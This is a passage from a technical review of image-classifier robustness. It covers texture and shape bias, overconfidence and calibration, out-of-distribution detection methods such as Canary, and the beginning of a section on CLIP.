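| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

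ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with the small tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear. They add that the earlier experiment may have treated local shape as texture.

The comparison between columns is uneven, however. Burgert and colleagues used nearly the same settings on other ImageNet pictures. By their measure, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the small tiles left about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 may well have lost less accuracy under the smoothing filter because about half the texture remained. A stronger filter would remove more texture but also blur the outlines, so the comparison is hard to make even.

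Shuffling also adds a grid of sharp edges where unrelated tiles meet. A network might fail because of these edges, even if the tiles contain enough information to classify the image. People are probably better at ignoring the grid. The modern training recipes also include edits that resemble shuffled tiles, such as pasting rectangles from one picture into another, so the improvement from 28% to 62% may partly come from training on cut-up pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

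The team mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. These are likely to be clear, typical examples with several good cues, so a network that loses one can still use the others to reach the same answer. An unusual photograph may have only one good cue, so the experiment probably understates how much a missing cue hurts performance on edge cases.

A further experiment avoids some of the imbalance by suppressing two cues at once. Networks did best with shape alone, did worse with texture alone, and failed almost completely with colour alone. This supports the claim that shape is the most useful cue in everyday photographs, though the experiment used the same imperfect suppression methods.

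### Scrambled silhouettes

Several experiments suggest that many networks respond to local shapes rather than the form of the whole object, so they would still classify a picture as an elephant if the trunk, ears and legs were in the wrong places.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by their overall shape. When they rearranged the parts of silhouettes, human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they instead made small changes along the outline, the networks failed, though people had no difficulty. They concluded that networks encode short pieces of edge and how neighbouring pieces relate, but don't appear to represent global shape at all.

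Baker and Elder tested the idea again in 2022 by cutting animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipping the bottom half from left to right and rejoining the halves. This keeps nearly all of the outline's local features but gives a bear, for example, legs that face the wrong way. The change made people less accurate but barely affected the networks' accuracy. Training methods and designs meant to make networks more like the brain did not change this result. Elder warned in York University's announcement, *Study: Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022), that this way of seeing could be dangerous in real-world applications.

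In one sense, the networks do better than people in these tests, because they still name the animal after its silhouette has been cut up. That may be useful when an object is partly hidden. The results show that networks are insensitive to how the parts are arranged, which would cause mistakes mainly when only the arrangement distinguishes two objects. Doshi and colleagues also point out that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette doesn't change it, and that black silhouettes hide subtle differences.

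### The same pieces, two objects

Doshi and colleagues therefore built pictures that a network can classify only by using the arrangement of their pieces. Each picture consists of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The team made the pictures with a diffusion model. At every step, the program calculated one correction to make the picture more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, and it applied both.

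The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score 1/81, or 1.2%. Making a network rely less on texture can't raise the score by itself, because both pictures in a pair contain exactly the same texture.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 61.3% | 5.5% |
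| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but their scores differ by 54 points. So a transformer that can relate distant parts of a picture won't necessarily learn to do so, and its ImageNet accuracy doesn't show whether it has. The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance.

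The small differences in the table mean little. All the published scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests the test has 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different categories. If so, ResNet-50 and the label-trained ViT-B/16 differ by only five pairs, which could easily be chance, whereas the two ViT-B/16 networks differ by 39.

The pictures' style is a less obvious difficulty, because they look like paintings in black on a grey background. ImageNet contains almost no paintings, while the web pictures that networks such as SigLIP train on include many. A network might fail on a painted wolf because the style is unfamiliar, even if it uses the arrangement of parts well.

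In other experiments, the team blocked the exchange of information between parts of the picture in DINOv2. Blocking exchange between distant parts in the middle layers greatly reduced the score, while blocking exchange between near neighbours had almost no effect. The network evidently uses long-range relations to tell the objects apart. The team also compared the features that networks compute for different pictures. In ResNet-50's last layer, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces had more similar features than two wolves made of different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring network, the two wolves had more similar features. An unfamiliar style alone would not readily explain this difference between the networks.

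### Outlines alone

Two studies from 2026 tested much larger groups of networks against people. Kato, He and colleagues at New York University compared human observers with more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), an article by the Swiss news outlet Südostschweiz, the pictures included solid black silhouettes, patches of texture with no outline, and scenes filled with many small copies of an object, which keep its inner details but destroy its overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and people consistently did better than the networks when only the silhouette was available.

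*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented outlines of objects from 12 categories, including bananas and shovels. People can mentally join such fragments into a continuous line, an ability called contour integration. Most of the networks failed as soon as the outlines were broken up.

These experiments show that people recognise objects from outlines better than networks do, but the reason is less clear. A silhouette differs from an ImageNet photograph in colour, surface and background, so it is far out of distribution for the network, while people have had years of practice with shadows, road signs and cartoons. A fair comparison would need networks with similar experience, and Cutler and colleagues note that the amount of training data strongly affects contour integration.

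They also gave a network this kind of practice by keeping all of a ViT's features fixed and retraining only its last layer to name the shape in their pictures with misleading surfaces. Accuracy on the shaded pictures rose from 62% to 98%. They infer that the network already had the necessary shape features but had been giving them too little weight.

This inference may be too strong. The 120,000 shaded pictures contain only 1,200 distinct views, each with 100 different surfaces. If the team chose the training pictures at random, the network trained on almost every view in the test. It could then have learned 1,200 outlines instead of the general form of an elephant. When the team trained it only on typical views, it still classified 92% of the unusual ones correctly. That result is more impressive, but the unusual views showed the same 100 models from other angles. Testing on new models of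 elephants and mugs would show whether the network had learned their general forms.

### Which claims really conflict

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three questions. A network *prefers* texture if it classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict. It *relies* on texture if its accuracy drops when texture is removed. It *can use* overall shape if it recognises an object from the arrangement of its parts alone.

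| Question | Test | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does texture win over shape? | Style transfer (Geirhos and colleagues) | 78% | 4% |
| How often does texture win over shape? | Textured outlines (Cutler and colleagues) | 44% | – |
| How much accuracy remains with less texture? | Smoothing (Burgert and colleagues) | 80% | 98% |
| How much accuracy remains without local shape? | 36 shuffled tiles (Burgert and colleagues) | 28% | 76% |
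| How often does it name both objects? | Anagrams (Doshi and colleagues) | 17% | above the best networks |

A network could prefer texture when it conflicts with shape and still keep most of its accuracy when texture is removed, because ordinary photographs also contain shape. The results for style transfer and smoothing are therefore compatible. Shape bias measures preference and the configural shape score measures ability, and the two only partly agree. Across the 86 networks, their correlation was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted pictures raised shape bias considerably but raised the configural shape score very little.

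Networks can rely mostly on shape and still be more biased towards texture than people are. Cutler and colleagues found both in the same experiment. Even in the results of Burgert and colleagues, reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%. The title of their paper is easy to misread. It means that texture is not the dominant cue, but texture can still matter more to networks than to people.

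The papers also agree about shape more than their titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues find that ResNet-50 depends on local shape, and in the experiments with scrambled silhouettes, networks used local shape and ignored the overall arrangement. Only one result mildly conflicts with this. ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy when the team cut images into nine large tiles and shuffled them, which shouldn't happen if it ignores arrangement. But the cuts may also have gone through useful parts such as wheels and faces. People certainly notice arrangement, yet they lost only 3%, so shuffling large tiles is a poor test of whether someone can use it.

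Both teams used the same formula and the same network design, so the difference between their results on style-transfer images and textured outlines is probably due to the images, and neither figure is the "true" texture bias of ResNet-50. The style-transfer images contain more texture, and some of the textures in the outlines are hard to identify.

Researchers also disagree about what causes texture bias. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that it comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. (Kayyam works for BrainChip, which sells brain-inspired processors.) This is plausible for overall shape, since convolutional filters combine nearby pixels first and ResNet-50 does poorly on the anagrams, but it is much less convincing as a general account. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 design retained more than twice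 as much accuracy on images with shuffled tiles, and ConvNeXtV2, also convolutional, did about as well as a standard transformer. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changes to cropping and blurring during training affected texture bias more than the architecture did. The architecture probably makes some features easier to learn, and the training data determines whether the network must learn the harder ones.

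### From artificial pictures to real failures

All these experiments use pictures that nobody would see in daily life. A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant has used texture, but using texture would help it recognize a real cat, which has cat fur. Relying on a cue causes frequent failures on natural photographs only if the cue is often misleading or absent in them.

Doshi and colleagues found that, across networks, the configural shape score correlated at 0.81 with robustness to noise and at 0.76 with the tendency to use the object instead of the background, measured on the swapped-background pictures. For ordinary shape bias, the correlations were only 0.62 and 0.32. However, networks with high scores tend to have far more training data, which could improve all of these abilities separately. The noise and background tests are also artificial.

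Changing how much a network relies on texture gives better evidence of whether that reliance causes its errors. If it were the main reason for errors on unusual surfaces, training on pictures repainted by style transfer should help a lot. In the first version of the ECCV challenge's dataset, this training recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost on unusual textures, and in the second version it recovered hardly any. Either texture bias causes only a small part of the errors, or the training changes the bias much less than its effect on style-transfer pictures suggests. Burgert and colleagues also cite work in which repainted training pictures improved robustness for reasons other than shape bias, and work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well networks generalise.

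The most direct test is to change one thing in a natural photograph that a network misclassifies and see whether the network then gets it right. The zooming and cropping experiments on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet did this for framing and recovered many correct answers. To test texture the same way, an experimenter could take the misclassified cars and chairs with strange surfaces from OOD-CV, digitally give them ordinary paint or upholstery, and count how many the network then recognises. Replacing one ordinary surface with another in a second set of pictures would show how much the editing itself affects the results.

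## Why wrong answers come with high confidence

A wrong label does less harm when its confidence is low, because the system can then pass the picture to a person. Many systems accept any answer above a fixed confidence, so when a classifier labels an overturned bus "boat" with a confidence of 0.99, no one checks the label. Unfamiliar poses and shortcut features explain why the label is wrong, but not why its confidence is high. Three causes raise the confidence: the loss that training minimises, the lack of a "none of these" answer, and features that point strongly to the wrong class.

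### Three causes of overconfidence

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The earlier bus photograph, with logits of 6, 1 and 0, has a p of 0.991 and a loss of 0.009. If training doubles the logits to 12, 2 and 0, the answer is still "bus", but p rises to 0.99995 and the loss falls to 0.00005. A network that already labels every training picture correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss just by enlarging its weights. The larger weights also make the network more confident in its wrong answers on new pictures.

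Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used it in all their networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their network for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, still had an average confidence of 75% on ordinary test images but was right on only 68% of them.

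The lack of a "none of these" answer matters when an image belongs to a class the network wasn't trained on. The training set contains no picture for which "none" would be correct, so the network's response to a horse is a side effect of learning to tell buses from cars and motorbikes. The missing answer allows high confidence but doesn't cause it. It also can't explain errors on the ECCV challenge's unusual images, because the correct label for each of them is on the list.

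An obvious remedy, adding a class called "other", only helps with things that resemble that class's training examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

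Misleading features affect classifiers under both kinds of shift. In the earlier example of buses and boats, 95% of the training pictures with water showed boats. A classifier that relies on the background therefore gives "boat" a confidence of 0.95 whenever it detects water. That confidence is exactly right on IID images, but it is just as high for a bus beside water. The softmax is working correctly here, so the classifier would need better features to improve.

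### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that many networks become almost certain of their answer for nearly any input that is large enough. The proof covers networks whose units are ReLUs, which output a value unchanged if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For a given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

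f(x) = Vx + a.

Different inputs switch on different units. The network therefore divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a. The proof has three steps:

1. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx form a straight ray. Every region is convex, which means that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. Because the number of regions is finite, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
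2. In this last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. If no two rows are identical, then for almost every x a single class m has the largest value of v_k · x.
3. The confidence in class m is

   1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(α(v_k − v_m) · x + a_k − a_m)).

Every (v_k − v_m) · x is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

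Suppose the values of v_k · x for three classes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the constants are zero. At α = 1 the confidence is 0.40, at α = 10 it is 0.87, and at α = 50 it is 0.99995. Confidence approaches 1 because the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. Dividing all logits by a constant is a common way to lower confidence, but a large enough α brings it back to the same level.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because their pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues had to multiply random noise by a median of 8.1 before their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and the results were no longer valid images. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images. At that multiple, about 88% of the values hit the maximum, so the images are mostly white with coloured dots.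 Valid images can therefore produce the same overconfidence, though a camera is unlikely to take images like these.

The team also tried to fix the problem through training. Half of the images in each training step were noise, and the loss rewarded equal probabilities across all classes for those images. In a stronger version, a search program first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, where equal probabilities would give 0.10.

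| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the known classes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, other objects | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Training on noise fixed the response to noise and greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, but it had no effect on photographs of other objects. This is good evidence that misleading features are a separate cause. Unlike noise, a photograph of an unknown animal shares fur, legs and grass with the known classes.

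### When outputs drift towards a cautious answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite pattern. As images became less like the training set, the network's outputs moved on average towards a constant answer, close to the best guess possible without seeing the image. For a training set of 500 buses, 300 cars and 200 motorbikes, that guess is 0.5 for bus, 0.3 for car and 0.2 for motorbike.

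The team tested networks on eight datasets, including ImageNet with sketches and renditions as the shifted images. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training images from the test images. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the cautious answer.

Their explanation is that the weights in the later layers respond strongly only to the few directions in feature space that training images use. The features of an unusual image lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds to every input, which alone give roughly the cautious answer. If the signal for the bus photograph shrank to a quarter and the constants were zero, its logits of 6, 1 and 0 would become 1.5, 0.25 and 0, and its confidence would fall from 0.99 to 0.66.

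The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues scaled an input up without limit, and the signal in the last layer grew with it. Kang and colleagues mostly used images with normal pixel values and unfamiliar content, for which the signal tends to shrink and predictions become more cautious. Their result is the better guide to edge cases such as an overturned bus or a drawing of a dog, which also have normal pixel values. Hein and colleagues' theorem matters more for inputs without fixed bounds, such as some sensor readings.

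However, the drift toward cautious predictions is often far from complete. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less confident on four other collections of photographs than on its own test set, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But its average confidence on them was still between 0.74 and 0.80, while a cautious prediction, spread evenly across the ten classes, would have a confidence of 0.10.

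A low average confidence can include individual predictions with very high confidence. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.5 to 80 of 100 unusual photographs and 0.99 to the other 20. The average is only 0.60, but a system that accepts any prediction with confidence above 0.9 will still accept those 20.

Misleading features can outweigh the drift toward the cautious answer, and Kang and colleagues report two such exceptions. Adversarial perturbations moved a digit classifier's outputs away from the cautious answer, and speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimates age. The network gave older estimates for noisier faces, and the team suspects that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

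The drift can be useful if the default answer is to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. The network abstained more often as the shift increased. An ordinary classifier received much less reward, but it could not abstain. A fairer comparison would be a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8, the point at which the expected reward is zero. The team tested such a rule only with confidences that they had first corrected using the shifted images.

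### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). A tester sorts the images into groups (bins) by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of images:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and n is the total. The table shows an invented classifier on 100 ordinary and 100 snowy photographs.

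| Photographs | Bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | high | 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | low | 40 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Snowy | high | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Snowy | low | 50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.05 on ordinary photographs and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.275 on snowy ones. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.825, while accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, which shows that a network can become less confident under shift and still be much more overconfident.

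The expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so for the CIFAR-100 network of Hein and colleagues it is at least seven points, even on IID images.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), an influential early comparison under shift, tested several methods on images with increasingly severe artificial damage and found that calibration worsened along with accuracy. One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on IID images. With T = 2, the bus photograph's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.88. A value of T that suits ordinary images is usually too small for shifted ones, where accuracy is lower. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better.

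Later networks are less overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest designs, particularly those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated and that their calibration worsened less under distribution shift. Neither network size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained the difference.

A well-calibrated classifier's confidence may not show which of its answers are wrong. A classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 70% of them has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. For that, it must be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer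 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers in modern ImageNet networks. For a ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.878 on ordinary images and averaged 0.854 over 77 shifted test sets. Under shift, wrong answers may get too much confidence, but they usually still get less than right ones. Checking the least confident answers first therefore keeps most of its benefit, but a confidence threshold chosen on ordinary images may let through far more errors than its designers expected.

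### Detecting images of new classes

OOD detection uses the same kind of ranking to separate images of known classes from images of new ones. Suppose three known images have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two new-class images have 0.95 and 0.50. The known image scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The score can come from different parts of the network:

- *Maximum softmax* is simply the confidence.
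- *Energy* detectors use log Σ exp(z), a smooth version of the largest logit. (The energy itself is this number with a minus sign.) Softmax can't tell logits of 6, 1 and 0 from −4, −9 and −10, but their energy scores are 6.0 and −4.0.
- *Feature distance* measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method finds the nearest class average and counts a deviation as larger if training features vary little in that direction. A nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to a nearby training image instead.

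How well these detection methods perform depends on how benchmark builders choose the new-class images. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-A, also built ImageNet-O, a test set of classes missing from ImageNet-1K. They kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, and detection on these images was close to guessing. Because of this selection, ImageNet-O, like ImageNet-A, can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

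*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on less selective collections. For ImageNet, it classed two harder collections as "near" and three easier ones as "far". The table gives AUROC in percent. Relative Mahalanobis compares the distance to a class with the distance to the whole training set. ASH removes or rescales many of the network's features before calculating an energy score.

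| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 86.4 | 89.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 |

No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best on ImageNet but the worst of these six on CIFAR-10. On the near group, years of work on detectors have gained only about two points over plain confidence. Training the network with AugMix and then using ASH raised the score to 82.2, so better features helped more than a better formula.

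The best far-group scores may be slightly too high because Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings on images held out from one of the three far collections. These validation images were separate from the test images but came from the same source. The underlying problem is that theory gives no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of new image will work on another (*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reviews the evidence).

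Edge cases make detection much harder. Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum setting counts damaged images, renditions and the ImageNetV2 photographs as known, because the classifier was trained on their classes. In this setting, the AUROC of maximum softmax on the near group fell from 76.0 to 60.8. A detector that flags a tapir will often also flag a snowy bus, which is a mistake if the classifier would have labelled the bus correctly. However, accuracy on the known images was only 54%, so many of the flags counted as false alarms would have stopped a wrong answer.

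The open-set track of the 2024 ECCV challenge used ImageNet-1K as the known classes and other ImageNet classes as the new ones. Feng and colleagues combined several detectors and averaged their results over altered copies of each image. Their AUROC of 79.77% ranked fifth, but they placed second overall because they ranked higher on FPR95. This metric is the share of one group, known or new, that a detector misjudges when its threshold is right for 95% of the other. Their FPR95 was 61.44%, which would be hard to accept in a working system.

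Even these figures may be optimistic, because most benchmarks take known and new images from different sources, so a detector can exploit differences in photographic style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses new-class images found in ImageNet's own validation set. Of 2,597 images that a relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class, annotators confirmed a specific outside class for 655. One was a Denison barb, a fish, which had been labelled "electric ray". With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the best classifier trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet accepted 64.4% of the new ones, and the best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%.

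These cases are more subtle than strange, since the original annotators mistook all of them for a known class and over half are close relatives of it. The training set probably contains such mistakes too, about 17,000 of them if they are as common there as in the validation set. A network trained on barbs labelled "electric ray" can be expected to give another barb that label with high confidence, because the picture is hardly out of distribution for it.

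### Training changes which detector works

A detector's score depends on features learned through someone else's training recipe. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) compared 296 vision transformers. The best Mahalanobis detectors accepted fewer than 30% of new-class images as familiar at the usual threshold when the models were pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection, but they commonly accepted more than 90% when the models were pre-trained on images with captions.

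The learning rate used for fine-tuning also mattered. At 0.01, most of the networks pre-trained on the larger collection rejected nearly all artificial noise, but at 0.03 they accepted at least 30% of it and often much more. Accuracy on ordinary images could be equally good at both rates, so a developer who looks only at accuracy might not notice the difference.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. No detector was best for every training recipe. On average, detection improved with accuracy up to the original ImageNet recipe, then became slightly worse for recipes that add strong regularisation, such as CutMix. The usual advice to improve the classifier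 first may therefore not always improve detection.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the best detectors from the geometry of a network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its average. They trained a simple model to shortlist detectors from eight such measurements. On a new network design, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55–80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. But this scoring favours the shortlist, because a user wouldn't know which detector on it is best. The main experiments also used small images, so the method needs testing on ImageNet.

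### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem. Users want to know whether an image comes from a different distribution, but feature detectors measure whether the image's features are unusual, and confidence detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known label fits. The answers to these three questions often differ.

An image from a new class can lack unusual features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on images of dogs. Because the network had not been trained to separate cats from dogs, their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.54. A network can also have low confidence on a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which lowers the confidence in any one of them. Confidence separated these photographs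 from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

To test how much information the features contain, the team trained a linear classifier on examples of both known and new images. Even this "oracle" made errors, and ordinary detectors did worse. Much of the gap arose because Mahalanobis distance gives weight to features that don't help. When the team used the new images to select the most useful feature directions, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one set of new images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which new images will appear can't choose them in advance.

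Outlier exposure trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unrelated images. In tests, it improved detection on most collections of new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than ten points. This makes it a poor choice for edge cases, where a person would want the correct label rather than a warning.

The dog example clearly supports the sound central point that no formula can recover a distinction the features don't contain. But calling the remaining errors irreducible goes too far, because the oracle was linear and a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. A detector can also be useful for a slightly different task. Low confidence on a photograph with two valid labels is sensible when the goal is to avoid wrong answers, even though it is a mistake when looking for new classes.

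*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds directly to the argument without disputing it, and describes a different fault, a benchmark whose "new" images included a class the network had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some apparent detection failures may therefore come from flawed tests, which better benchmarks can fix. The paper accepts that real detectors still perform worse than an oracle on clean benchmarks.

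### Canary and silent, confident failures

Shin and Kim ask whether a classifier's answer is wrong, which is more practical than asking whether the image comes from a different distribution. Confidence is a natural starting point for detecting wrong answers, and most OOD detectors do worse. In Shin and Kim's shifted ImageNet tests, Mahalanobis distance ranked the ViT-B/16's right answers above its wrong ones in only 42% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

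Confidence has a blind spot, however. It compresses the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 into a single number. Around any given image, there are 767 independent directions in which small changes to the features leave the confidence almost unchanged. Shin and Kim looked for useful information in those directions. Their method, Canary, needs no further training of the network:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the network labels correctly. Find the 512 directions in which they vary most and remove them. What is left of each image's features is its residual.
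2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the hundredth-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert both the confidence and this distance into a rank between 0 and 1 by comparing them with correctly labelled validation images. A high rank means that the value is typical of a correct answer.
4. Combine the two ranks, s_m for confidence and s_r for the residual:

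   S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r.

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images. It ranged from 0.95 for networks with reliable confidences to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, so confidence always gets the larger weight.

Suppose w is 0.9. An image with a confidence rank of 0.8 and a residual rank of 0.02, which means its residual is very untypical, scores −0.59. An image with a confidence rank of 0.6 and a residual rank of 0.5 scores −0.53. Canary therefore rates the second answer as more reliable, even though the first has higher confidence.

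| AUROC for right against wrong answers | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Canary | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Canary's gains over confidence are small, from less than 0.1 percentage points for ViT-B/16 to 0.9 points for EfficientNet-B4. Shin and Kim's main measure is how much the error rate among accepted answers exceeds that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all possible thresholds. Canary reduced this excess by 11% for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence is the least reliable, but by less than 1% for ViT-B/16.

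Canary's consistency is more impressive. Across five networks, each tested on 77 shifted test sets, it did at least as well as confidence in 382 of 385 cases, and the three losses were tiny. Other detectors sometimes failed badly. But 375 of the cases are ImageNet-C corruptions and only ten are ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, so the result is mostly evidence about synthetic corruptions, although Shin and Kim report the largest gains on natural shifts. On ObjectNet, which they kept for a final test, the standard ViT-B/16 gained almost nothing, and a ViT-B/16 with less reliable confidences gained about one percentage point.

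Canary can't detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. If an overturned bus produces nearly the same features as an ordinary boat, the classifier's confidence and the residual will both look normal. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit and suggest adding information from outside the final features, such as the raw image.

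## Whether training on web-scale data removes the failures

The ECCV challenge limited teams to ImageNet and the organisers' own training photographs. Since 2021, developers have also trained networks on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which include drawings, toys, snowy streets and badly lit snapshots. These networks do much better on most of the older robustness tests. They may have learned features that work on unfamiliar images, or they may have seen images like the test images during training.

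### How CLIP classifies an image

OpenAI released CLIP, the best known of these networks, in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that each picture's list is closer to its own caption's list than to the lists of other captions in the same batch. Researchers call this objective a contrastive loss.

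To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a bus", and CLIP compares the photograph with every sentence. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. It then multiplies the similarities by a constant τ and applies softmax:

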